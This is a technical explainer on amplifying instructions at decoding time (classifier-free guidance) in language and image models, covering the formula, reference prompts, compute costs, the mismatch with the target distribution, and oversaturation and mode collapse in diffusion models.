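# Costs of amplifying instructions at decoding time in language models

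## What does it mean to amplify an instruction while a model is writing?

Instruction amplification is a technique for making a language model follow an instruction more strongly without retraining the model or rewording the instruction. The software that runs the model gets two predictions of the next word, one with the instruction and one without, and treats the difference as the instruction's effect. It exaggerates that effect, picks a word from the result, and repeats until the text is complete. The technique comes from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance and where too much of it spoils the pictures.

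Researchers extended amplification to text because language models often neglect developers' instructions. Developers of chat applications put standing instructions, including safety rules, in a system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that applies throughout and should override conflicting requests from the user. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put between one and twenty if-then rules into the system prompt of a text-adventure game and triggered them with prepared messages. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, could handle a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the list grew. Real system prompts collected from two public stores of assistants contained 5.1 rules on average. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is told to answer as a six-year-old but still states the melting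 point of iron as 1,538 degrees. They blame the training that makes models helpful and articulate by default, which an instruction to behave otherwise is often too weak to overcome.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. The decoder, the program that picks the token, draws one according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Before applying softmax, the decoder can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above one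 spreads it more evenly.

Amplification acts on the logits too. The instructed logits are those that the model computes with the instruction in its prompt. The reference logits are those that it computes from some other prompt, the reference prompt, which in the simplest case is the same text minus the instruction. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, gave the rule for language models:

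amplified logits = reference logits + γ × (instructed logits − reference logits)

γ sets the instruction's strength. At γ = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at γ = 1 the reference logits cancel and the model decodes as usual. At γ = 2 every logit moves twice as far from the reference as it would at γ = 1. The decoder appends the token it picks to both prompts, so the two predictions continue the same text.

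The rule has an equivalent form in probabilities. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and softmax ignores such constants. Replacing logits by log-probabilities and raising *e* to both sides gives

p(amplified) ∝ p(instructed)^γ / p(reference)^(γ−1)

where ∝ means that the decoder still has to divide by the total over the vocabulary. It helps to rewrite the right-hand side as p(instructed) × [p(instructed) / p(reference)]^(γ−1). The decoder starts from the ordinary probability and multiplies it by a ratio that records how much likelier the instruction made the token. If the instruction changes no token's probability at some position, every ratio is one and the strength makes no difference there.

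When the reference prompt contains no instruction, Bayes' rule makes the ratio proportional to the probability that the instruction was present, given that this token appeared. In effect, the model serves as its own classifier of instructed text, which is where the term "classifier-free" comes from. The formula is exact for a single token but only approximate for a whole answer, because the decoder renormalises at every step.

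### Three tokens and a threshold

Suppose a user asks for something a safety instruction forbids, and the answer can begin with "Sure", "Sorry", or a junk token that makes no sense either way. This example uses the method's actual arithmetic with invented numbers.

| First token | Without the instruction | With it (γ = 1) | Ratio | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2 with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
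| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| "Sorry" | 0.1999 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.015 | 0.63 |
| junk | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0 |

The instruction nearly doubles the probability of a refusal, but under ordinary decoding the model is still more likely to comply. At γ = 2 the weights are 0.60² / 0.80 = 0.45 for "Sure", 0.39² / 0.1999 ≈ 0.76 for "Sorry" and 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1 for the junk token, and dividing by their sum of 2.21 gives the probabilities in the table. "Sorry" is now more likely than "Sure", as intended, but the junk token is more likely than either. The instruction raised its probability a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the rule favors large relative increases however low the starting probability. At γ = 3 the decoder would choose the junk token 98% of the time.

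Lowering the temperature would change the same prediction differently. A temperature of one half squares the instructed probabilities and leaves "Sure" at about 0.70, "Sorry" at 0.30 and the junk token near zero. Temperature can only sharpen or flatten the probabilities, while amplification can also change the order of the tokens, for better or worse.

The usual remedy is a plausibility threshold, which excludes any token whose ordinary probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction at one tenth, the cutoff in the example is 0.06. This removes the junk token, at 0.01, and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the filter for a method that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. The filter was needed because a junk token could have the largest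 difference. In one passage where the right continuation was "1961", the string "NetMessage" had the largest difference, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. The problem grows quickly with strength. Under the amplification rule, these probabilities give "NetMessage" a weight before normalising of about 0.0001 at γ = 2 and about 4 at γ = 3.

Mu and colleagues added the threshold to instruction amplification, with the fraction set to one tenth, and found modest gains. They acknowledge that the rule then loses its simple probabilistic interpretation. The threshold can also fail to remove unwanted tokens. In the example, it would still keep a stray token with an instructed probability of 0.07, however rare that token was without the instruction. It can also remove the token the instruction was meant to promote. If the instruction had raised "Sorry"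 only to 0.05, the threshold would have removed it, and no amplification strength could have brought it back.

It also matters whether the decoder filters tokens before or after amplification. Many decoders already discard unlikely tokens by nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method that combines separate models, cuts the tail of the base model's distribution before adjusting it, so that no token can return from the tail. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), which amplifies the effect of a document, applies nucleus sampling to the adjusted distribution. In the three-token example, a 90% filter removes the junk token if applied before amplification but keeps all three tokens if applied afterwards, because amplification has made the junk token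 the most likely.

### How the rule reached language models, and its many scales

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the rule for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Earlier guidance used a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push the image towards a label. Ho and Salimans instead trained a single network and dropped the labels at random during training, so that it learned to estimate the noise both with and without a label. They then multiplied the labelled estimate by (1 + w) and subtracted w times the unlabelled one. They wanted to trade variety for better individual samples, as a low temperature does in other generators. Sanchez and colleagues observe that language models need no such special training, because they can already continue a text with the prompt removed.

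Meanwhile, research on text had reached nearly the same formula by contrasting models. Liu and colleagues added to GPT-2's logits the difference between the logits of two fine-tuned models, an "expert" trained on inoffensive comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. When they dropped the expert, the rule became (1 + α) times the base logits minus α times the toxic model's, which is amplification with a second model in place of a reference prompt. Li and colleagues reasoned that repetition and drift are more common in small models, so text that a large model favours and a small one does not is probably good. They ranked the plausible tokens only by the difference between the two models' predictions, which is the limit that amplification approaches as γ grows. They also noted that one model could make both predictions if it made the weaker one from a shortened context, and that this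 amounts to an objective already used for dialogue systems. The term in their title, "contrastive decoding", now refers to the whole family of methods that choose tokens by the difference between two predictions.

Methods that contrast a single model's predictions existed before 2023. Besides the dialogue objective, Shi and colleagues mention coherence boosting, a 2021 method that contrasted a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from a short part of it. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues compared predictions with and without a prompt. Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding, also from 2023, compared predictions with and without a document, to make the model rely on the document rather than on outdated knowledge from its training. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used the same contrast to adjust the influence of personal details, such as "I am a toddler"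 placed before a request to explain Newton's second law. Dong and colleagues applied the contrast to system prompts.

Almost all of these works measure strength differently, so the table converts their scales to γ. It also converts the scales of three more works, on diffusion models: the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) and *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025).

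| Work | Symbol for strength | Conversion | Value for ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues; Mu and colleagues | γ | γ | 1 |
| *Generative Models* | λ | λ = γ | 1 |
| *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* | w | w = γ | 1 |
| Ho and Salimans | w | w = γ − 1 | 0 |
| *Normalized Attention Guidance* | φ | φ = γ − 1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, without the expert | α | α = γ − 1 | 0 |
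| Shi and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | α | α = γ − 1 | 0 |
| He and colleagues | λ | λ = γ − 1 | 0 |

A reported strength of 1 can therefore mean no amplification at all or a doubling of the instruction's effect. Both w and λ are used with each meaning, and some diffusion papers write ω for γ. Li and colleagues and Mu and colleagues use α for the plausibility threshold, not for a strength. The scale can differ even within one paper. He and colleagues use the exponent λ in their formula for the probability of a whole text, but their rule for single tokens implies 1 + λ. On the common scale, the strengths used for text are fairly low. Shi and colleagues set γ to 1.5 for summaries and to 2 where a document contradicts the model's memory, and Dong and colleagues advise starting between 1.5 and 2.

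### What the reference prompt isolates

Amplification strengthens whatever differs between the two prompts, which may be more than the user intended or something different from it. The choice of reference prompt therefore matters as much as the strength of the amplification.

The simplest choice is to contrast the instruction with no instruction at all, but this is also the least precise, because an instruction introduces a subject and a tone as well as setting a rule. He et al. point out that the context "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes all talk of science more likely, simply by mentioning it. To measure how far a text reflects such a trait, they therefore contrast the statement with its opposite, "I am of high STEM proficiency". Both statements raise the same subject, so its effect cancels and the effect of the proficiency level remains. By the same reasoning, contrasting a safety instruction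 with no instruction should amplify talk about safety as well as the decision to refuse.

Using a default system prompt as the reference cancels much of this. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a chatbot's stock prompt, which ends by telling the model to "write an appropriate response", with a copy that asked for a "sad response". Everything the two prompts share, including the mere presence of a system prompt, drops out of the difference, which leaves the departure from the assistant's normal manner. Dong and colleagues use "You are a helpful assistant" as their reference for the same purpose.

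Mu and colleagues tried a narrower contrast for prompts with explicit rules. One of their test prompts describes a guessing game whose answer is "submarine" and gives two rules: the model must not repeat the answer, and it must reply "Correct" if the user types it. The reference prompt describes the same game without the rules, so the contrast amplifies only the rules. A reference with no system prompt would amplify the game description as well.

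The reference prompt can also state the opposite of the instruction. Dong and colleagues did this for assistants restricted to one field, using a reference prompt that describes an overly helpful assistant who answers every question regardless of its role. Pairing the instruction with its opposite isolates the choice between two behaviours. However, someone has to write down the unwanted behaviour, and amplification moves the model away from that particular description, which may not cover every unwanted behaviour.

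*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compares different references for amplification. In one test, the model is asked to give a well-known quotation the wrong last word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early", so that the instruction conflicts with the model's memory. Across six models, ordinary sampling produced the requested ending 66.0% of the time. Amplifying against a prompt without the instruction raised this to 69.1%. A reference that kept the instruction but asked for some other word gave about twice the gain, reaching 72.0%. One that asked for the memorised ending reached 72.7%, though the difference between these last two could be chance. The paper attributes the larger gains to changing only the requested word, which isolates the instruction's target, whereas removing the instruction takes away the whole request. The advantage was smaller when the amplified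 instruction was to answer from a given passage. There, using the opposite instruction as the reference beat leaving the instruction out by only 0.6 points on the paper's overall score.

Lee and colleagues' measurements on passages also show how the choice of reference can amplify something other than the instruction. Context-aware decoding contrasts the full prompt with the question alone, which removes the passage and also alters the instruction to use it. To separate the two effects, they replaced first the instruction and then the passage, and recorded how far each change lowered the log-probability of the words the model had written. Replacing the passage had 22 times as large an effect, taking the median over the six models, so context-aware decoding mostly amplifies the passage rather than the instruction to use it. This can make answers worse. Asked in what year the US hockey team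 won the Olympics, with a passage that gives 1960, Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly under ordinary sampling, but under context-aware decoding it replies that the answer is "not provided". The model was already likely to give the date without the passage, so the passage hardly raised the date's probability, and the decoding rule favoured words that are likely only when a passage is present.

Contrasts between models show a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues subtracted the toxic model from plain GPT-2, without a matching inoffensive model, the text was less fluent and less varied than with the matched pair. They attributed this to a less effective contrast.

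### What it costs to run

Amplification needs two passes through the model for every token, one for each prompt. It also needs two caches, because the model stores intermediate results for each prompt to avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at each step. Both passes use the same weights, which are usually the largest item in memory. Sanchez and colleagues estimate that amplification almost doubles the computation. Dong and colleagues give about the same figure but suggest that shared caches could reduce it. Computation increases in proportion to the number of references. Lee and colleagues, who contrast with two references at once, measured 3.1 times the generation time of ordinary sampling.

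Sanchez and colleagues compared amplified models with ordinary models twice their size, which need about as much computation but more memory. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each did better on two of the other four. Amplification is therefore attractive when memory is limited, but has little advantage over a larger model when computing power is the constraint.

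Access is a harder constraint, because the decoder must see the logits, or the probabilities derived from them, under both prompts at every step. Dong and colleagues therefore tested only models with public weights. According to He and colleagues, a commercial service also works if it returns log-probabilities, but such services may return them for only some tokens. When Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's interface gave them the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and they could reweight only those. They ran their expert and anti-expert models on their own machines, so only GPT-3's probabilities were incomplete. When both prompts go to the same service, a token can appear on the instructed list but not on the reference list, and the tokens that the instruction raises most are the most likely to be missing from the reference list. The company that serves a model doesn't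 have this problem, but a customer whose interface returns only finished text cannot use the method.

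## What distribution does an amplified decoder sample from?

The amplification rule sets the probability of each next token, but users read whole answers. Its derivation also starts from whole answers and leads to a distribution that the decoder only approximates.

### Counting the instruction's evidence γ times

Sanchez and colleagues start from a target distribution over complete texts:

target(text) ∝ P(text) × P(instruction | text)^γ

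P(text) is the probability that the model would write the text without the instruction. P(instruction | text) is the probability that the prompt contained the instruction, judging only from the text. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the language model's own predictions:

P(instruction | text) = P(text | instruction) × P(instruction) / P(text)

P(instruction) is the same for every text, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Substituting the rest gives

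target(text) ∝ P(text | instruction)^γ / P(text)^(γ−1)

This is the rule for single tokens, now applied to whole texts.

At γ = 2, the instruction counts as two independent pieces of evidence. In the earlier safety example, the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are about 0.25 without the instruction, and the instruction multiplies them by 2.6. Multiplying once gives 0.65, so "Sure" is still more likely, but multiplying twice gives 1.69, which puts "Sorry" ahead. Because there is only one instruction, any γ above 1 deliberately overstates the evidence. The model's best prediction of how someone given the instruction would write is still the one at γ = 1, so a higher γ has to be justified by the answers it produces.

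If the reference prompt also contains an instruction, the evidence term becomes the odds that the text came from the instructed prompt rather than the reference prompt.

### What counts as evidence

A text can reveal an instruction in ways other than obeying it. If a safety policy written in formal language makes the model write more formally, then formal prose is evidence of the policy, so amplification makes the prose even more formal. The same applies to length. Suppose an instruction raises the chance that an answer stops after any given sentence from 10% to 20%, which halves the average length from ten sentences to five. At γ = 2, the chance of stopping is 36% and the average answer has fewer than three sentences, whether or not the instruction asked for brevity.

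The wording and layout of a prompt can greatly affect logits. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) fitted a regression that predicted next-token logits from the question and the template around it. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. Any difference in format between the two prompts can therefore have a large effect once amplified. Some evidence suggests that format differences aren't the main source of the gains. Dong and colleagues tried five paraphrases of a system prompt on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and amplification helped with all of them. Restructuring the prompt without amplifying it did not explain the improvement.

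Errors in the probabilities of rare tokens are a different problem, because they carry no information about the instruction. Suppose a thousand tokens should each have a probability of one in a million under both prompts, but the model overestimates them tenfold when the instruction is present. Under ordinary decoding, their combined probability is 1%. At γ = 3, each has a weight of (10⁻⁵)³ / (10⁻⁶)² = 0.001, so their total weight is about the same as that of all the sensible tokens, and the decoder picks one of them about half the time. The plausibility threshold would exclude them all.

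Whether amplification helps therefore depends on whether texts that reveal the instruction more clearly also tend to follow it better.

### The factors that token-by-token decoding leaves out

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. It may seem to follow that multiplying the amplified token probabilities gives the target, and Sanchez and colleagues connect the two with a proportionality sign. But at every step the decoder divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to one:

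Z(prefix) = sum over all tokens of p(token | prefix, instruction)^γ / p(token | prefix)^(γ−1)

The prefix is the text written so far. A proportionality sign can hide a constant, but Z changes with the prefix, so different texts have different factors. What the decoder actually samples from is

decoder(text) = [P(text | instruction)^γ / P(text)^(γ−1)] / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

with one Z for each token. This matches the target only if the product of the Zs is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the corresponding condition for low-temperature sampling, and notes that it generally fails. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which blends the logits of two models by a similar formula, openly calls its token-level version an approximation.

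An invented example with two-token texts shows the difference. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5, with or without the instruction. The instruction raises the probability that the second token is x from 0.5 to 0.9 after A, and changes nothing after B.

| Text | Without the instruction | With it (γ = 1) | Decoder at γ = 2 | Target at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0.614 |
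| A y | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| All texts with A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The target weights are 0.45² / 0.25 = 0.81 for "A x", 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01 for "A y", and 0.25 for each text that starts with B. Texts that start with A therefore have 0.82 of a total weight of 1.32, or 62%. The decoder chooses A only half the time because the instruction doesn't change the first token's probabilities, leaving nothing to amplify. After A, it raises the probability of x from 0.9 to 0.99, but by then the first token is fixed. The decoder omits the factor Z, which is 1.64 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying its first-token probabilities of 0.5 by these factors gives the target weights of 0.82 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap widens as γ increases. The target probability of A is 0.74 at γ = 3 and 0.90 at γ = 5, while the decoder's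 stays at 0.50.

For γ above one, Z equals one where the instruction changes nothing and exceeds one everywhere else. Its logarithm is γ − 1 times the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart the model's distributions with and without the instruction are. The target therefore gives extra weight to openings that lead to positions where the instruction matters, but the decoder cannot take those later positions into account when it samples the opening.

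A developer may not want the exact target, however. Suppose B begins a harmless answer to which a safety rule does not apply, while A leads up to a refusal. The target gives more weight to A, because a refusal is evidence of the rule and a harmless answer is not. The target can also give more weight to texts simply because they are longer. If Z averages 1.05 per token, another hundred tokens multiply a text's weight, relative to the decoder's, by about 130. With no limit on length, the weights can add up to infinity, and then the target does not exist.

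Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured a gap of this kind in GPT-2. They multiplied the model's predictions under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find completions that were likely under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, normalising either at every token or once over the complete strings. As a check, they also scored the completions under the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores correlated with this check at 0.958, and the token-level scores at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. The token-level version gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely first word under both prompts even though few of its continuations suit both. The experiment multiplies two predictions,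 whereas amplification divides by one of them, so the figures do not carry over directly, but the missing factors arise in the same way. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show a parallel problem in guided image models, where neither of two standard samplers produces the corresponding target distribution.

### How this differs from lowering the temperature

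An amplified decoder samples tokens in proportion to p(instructed)^γ / p(reference)^(γ−1). Sampling at a temperature of 1/γ uses only the numerator. The two distributions match only where the reference gives every token the same probability. Elsewhere, the division penalises tokens that were likely under the reference, which is how "Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure" in the safety example.

A low temperature also sharpens predictions that the instruction does not affect, whereas amplification leaves them unchanged. Amplification can even make the model less confident. If there are two possible tokens and the instruction lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.8, amplification at γ = 2 lowers it further, to 0.64, but a temperature of one half raises it to 0.94. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls γ an inverse temperature,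 but in its derivation γ applies only to the evidence for the condition, not to the model's whole prediction.

Lowering the temperature at each token also differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares low-temperature decoding with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and normalises once. In one example, the token *a* has one possible continuation, giving a text with probability 0.40, and *b* has two, giving texts with probability 0.25 each (the total is 0.9, which does not affect the comparison). With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each text before adding them, so *a* gets more weight than *b*, 0.16 to 0.125. Low-temperature decoding adds them before squaring, so *b* gets more weight, 0.25 to 0.16. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning,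 where a promising first step may lead only to mediocre solutions.

When the reference distribution is flat, the target distribution for amplified text is the power distribution. Most of the evidence on correcting the mismatch comes from sampling in this case.

### Correcting the mismatch by resampling

The decoder already computes the missing factors, because it needs each Z to normalise its probabilities, but it can use them only by comparing several answers. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore writes many answers in parallel. It draws each answer's next token by the usual token-level rule and multiplies that answer's weight by Z. When the weights become too uneven, it resamples by duplicating heavy answers, dropping light ones and resetting the weights. In the example with A and B, a hundred answers would split about evenly at the first token. After the second, the fifty that began with A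 would have a total weight of 82 and the fifty that began with B a total of 50, so resampling would leave about 62 answers that begin with A. With only one answer, the method reduces to ordinary decoding.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, applied this to the power distribution with α = 4 and 64 copies. They also ran Karan and Du's sampler, which uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It repeatedly picks a position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 mathematics problems solved and the response time relative to ordinary decoding.

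| Model | Ordinary decoding | Temperature of 1/4 | Metropolis-Hastings | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 (28.3×) | 71.5 (1.6×) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 (18.2×) | 76.1 (1.5×) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 (16.1×) | 51.4 (3.1×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 (19.3×) | 77.8 (1.6×) |

Sequential Monte Carlo beat the token-level version by 3.6 to 8.7 points, but some of that gain comes from having 64 attempts. When Azizi and colleagues drew 64 complete answers from each of the two Qwen2.5 models and kept the most probable one, the models scored 67.0% and 71.4%, so the correction accounts for less than five points of the gain.

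The response times also understate the computation required. Sixty-four copies need 64 times as many token predictions, and the answer arrives quickly only because the hardware computes them together. A server already filled with other users' requests has no spare capacity for this, and amplification would add a reference pass for every copy. In long answers, a few copies can also accumulate nearly all the weight. Azizi and colleagues reduce this problem by raising α gradually over the first hundred tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0% without the gradual start, and to 72.6% without resampling.

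The gains look smaller for combinations of prompts, which are closer to instruction amplification. Chan and colleagues multiplied the predictions from two prompts for the same task. When Phi-4 sorted words alphabetically, ten copies raised accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5%, with overlapping margins of error. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote structured data, the average time rose from 1.9 seconds with token-level combination to 4.6 seconds with ten copies and 19.5 seconds with 75. The quality of the approximation levelled off at about 10 to 25 copies. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combined predictions from several lines of reasoning and restored the missing factors in the same way. This mostly changed the surface form of the answers rather than task performance, so the paper kept the token-level method, which takes less compute.

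Diffusion models have an equivalent correction. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derived weights for guided image generation and reported better text-to-image results. Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extended the method to masked diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions over several steps. Their targets include the amplification formula, but their language experiments tested sharpening and products of prompts. On two sets of programming problems, the corrected sampler solved more problems than sharpening without weights. They also steered a protein model towards sequences that another model rated as natural, and resampling raised the ratings but lowered sequence diversity from 0.76 to 0.71. None of these experiments corrected an ordinary language model that was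 amplifying an instruction, so the benefit there is still a guess.

Even a perfect sampler can make the final answers worse. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined power sampling with self-consistency, which draws several solutions and takes the most common answer. With α = 4, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Sharpening can lower accuracy even when it raises the total probability of correct solutions. If three moderately likely solutions share the right answer and one very likely solution gives a wrong one, the right answer may win the vote before sharpening and lose it afterwards. Yang and colleagues also found that the same exponent barely changed the distribution for some problems and nearly collapsed it for others. The effect of a fixed γ is likely to be just as uneven, because it depends on how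 far the instruction moves the model's predictions in each case.

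## What goes wrong when guidance is turned up in image models?

Guided image models also miss their target distribution, and the damage is easy to see in images. As guidance strength rises, colours turn garish (oversaturation) and pictures made from the same prompt start to look alike (mode collapse). Unlike oversaturation, mode collapse is visible only when someone compares many pictures. The two failures are separate, and Sadat, Hilliges and Weber observed in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) that methods that restore variety can leave the colours as garish as before.

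### From noise to image

Developers train a diffusion model on images with varying amounts of added random noise. Given a noisy image and a prompt, the network estimates the noise, and subtracting that estimate gives a prediction of the clean image. To make a new image, the sampling program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and moves a small step towards the predicted image until the noise is gone, which takes tens or hundreds of steps. With guidance, the program runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and multiplies the difference between the two noise estimates by γ, as a text decoder does with logits. Changing the sign and scale of a noise estimate gives a small change that would make the noisy image more probable. The rule therefore has the same form in probabilities as in text, but only for images at that level of noise.

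Text-to-image models depend on guidance far more than language models do. *Generative Models* lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it. Bradley and Nakkiran note that without guidance, even large models tend to produce incoherent pictures that do not match the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear. Lowering the temperature instead does not work well, because the obvious ways to do this in a diffusion model, such as adding less noise during sampling, give blurry images, according to Ho and Salimans.

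Patel, Salamanca and Barba point out in *Bridging the Gap* (2023) that if both noise estimates are good, a value between them is probably good too, but a value beyond them may not be. Any γ above 1 gives a value beyond them, so there is reason to expect trouble at high strengths. Developers use values well above 1 in practice, and Patel and colleagues cite guidance values from 3 to 13 in published image and video models.

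### Clearer pictures, less variety

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance strength with two scores, both based on Inception, an image classifier trained on photographs. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the classifier's internal features in generated images with those in real ones. Lower is better, and FID rises if the images look wrong or vary less than real images do. The Inception Score uses the classifier's labels. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and when the images cover many classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that always produced the same perfect picture of each class would score very well.

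The table gives their results for images 128 pixels wide from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each row summarises 50,000 generated images.

| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both FID and the Inception Score. Beyond γ = 1.3, FID gets worse while the Inception Score keeps rising up to γ = 5. By γ = 2, FID is slightly worse than with no guidance. Each picture becomes easier to recognise, but the set as a whole looks less like real photographs. For images 64 pixels wide, FID was 1.8 at γ = 1, best at γ = 1.1, and much worse, at 26.2, by γ = 5.

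Developers use much stronger guidance than the setting that gives the best FID. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, introduced Google's Imagen and reported its headline FID with a strength of only 1.35 in the model that lays out the picture. They found that stronger guidance made images match their prompts better, and they caution that FID does not fully match people's judgments of quality. Bradley and Nakkiran go further and argue that a set of generated images can look better than the real distribution. Pictures from the web are often cluttered and a user may prefer an isolated subject, so on this view the purpose of guidance is to depart somewhat from the training data.

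They also suggest that guidance helps by keeping samples near typical images, where a network's estimates are more accurate than for unusual ones. In a small experiment, they trained a network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and compared its samples with those from the exact formula. Without guidance, the two sets differed away from the cluster. At γ = 3, both concentrated on the cluster and the difference shrank. Guidance may therefore improve images partly by avoiding the network's mistakes, but this also reduces variety.

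### Oversaturation

Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their samples at γ = 4 but did not explain them. Saharia and colleagues traced the problem to predicted pixel values outside the training images' range of −1 to 1. If the network predicts 0.3 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.6 with it, the guided prediction is 0.9 at γ = 2, 1.2 at γ = 3 and 2.7 at γ = 8. When a prediction exceeds 1, the sampler still uses it to build the next step's input. The network then receives an image unlike any it was trained on, and its errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Saharia and colleagues found that the images became unnatural and that sampling sometimes diverged.

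Attempts to fix the problem partly support this account. Limiting every predicted pixel to the range from −1 to 1 prevented the blank images that very strong guidance otherwise produced, but the colours stayed too strong and detail was still missing. A pixel cut from 2.7 to 1 is still at the extreme, and so are its neighbours. Dividing the whole prediction by a high percentile of its pixel values, which moves most of those pixels back inside the range, gave much more realistic images.

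But a fixed range cannot be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion and many later models also oversaturate, and they work on a compressed representation of the image whose values have no such limits. Sadat and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both cases. They treat the predicted image as a vector and split the guidance update into two parts, one parallel to the prediction and one at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies every value in the image by the same factor, like turning up the contrast on a screen. If this part is 5% as long as the prediction, guidance at γ = 10 multiplies the values by 1.45 in a single step.

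When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part, saturation rose and the picture barely improved, while applying only the perpendicular part improved quality without the oversaturated colours. They built a method that shrinks the parallel part, caps the size of each update and discourages repeated updates in the same direction. On an ImageNet model at γ = 4, it reduced average saturation from 0.46 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the step that shrinks the parallel part, saturation still fell to 0.37, probably because the cap on each update also limits its parallel part.

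Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, studied where oversaturation builds up in an image. When they removed the high frequencies (edges and textures) from both predictions at every step, the images lost detail but were still oversaturated. They then divided the low-frequency signal (broad areas of colour and brightness) into regions that changed little from one step to the next and regions that changed a lot. Setting the slow-changing regions to zero reduced the oversaturation, while doing the same to the fast-changing regions did not and sometimes ruined the image.

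Their explanation is that small pushes in the same direction add up. If each of 20 steps raises a pixel by 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.7. If the pushes are five times larger, it ends at 1.5. Pushes that alternate between +0.03 and −0.03 cancel at any strength. This arithmetic leaves out the network's response to an overly bright patch, which it could darken at the next step. The account by Saharia and colleagues suggests that this correction may fail because the network never trained on patches so bright.

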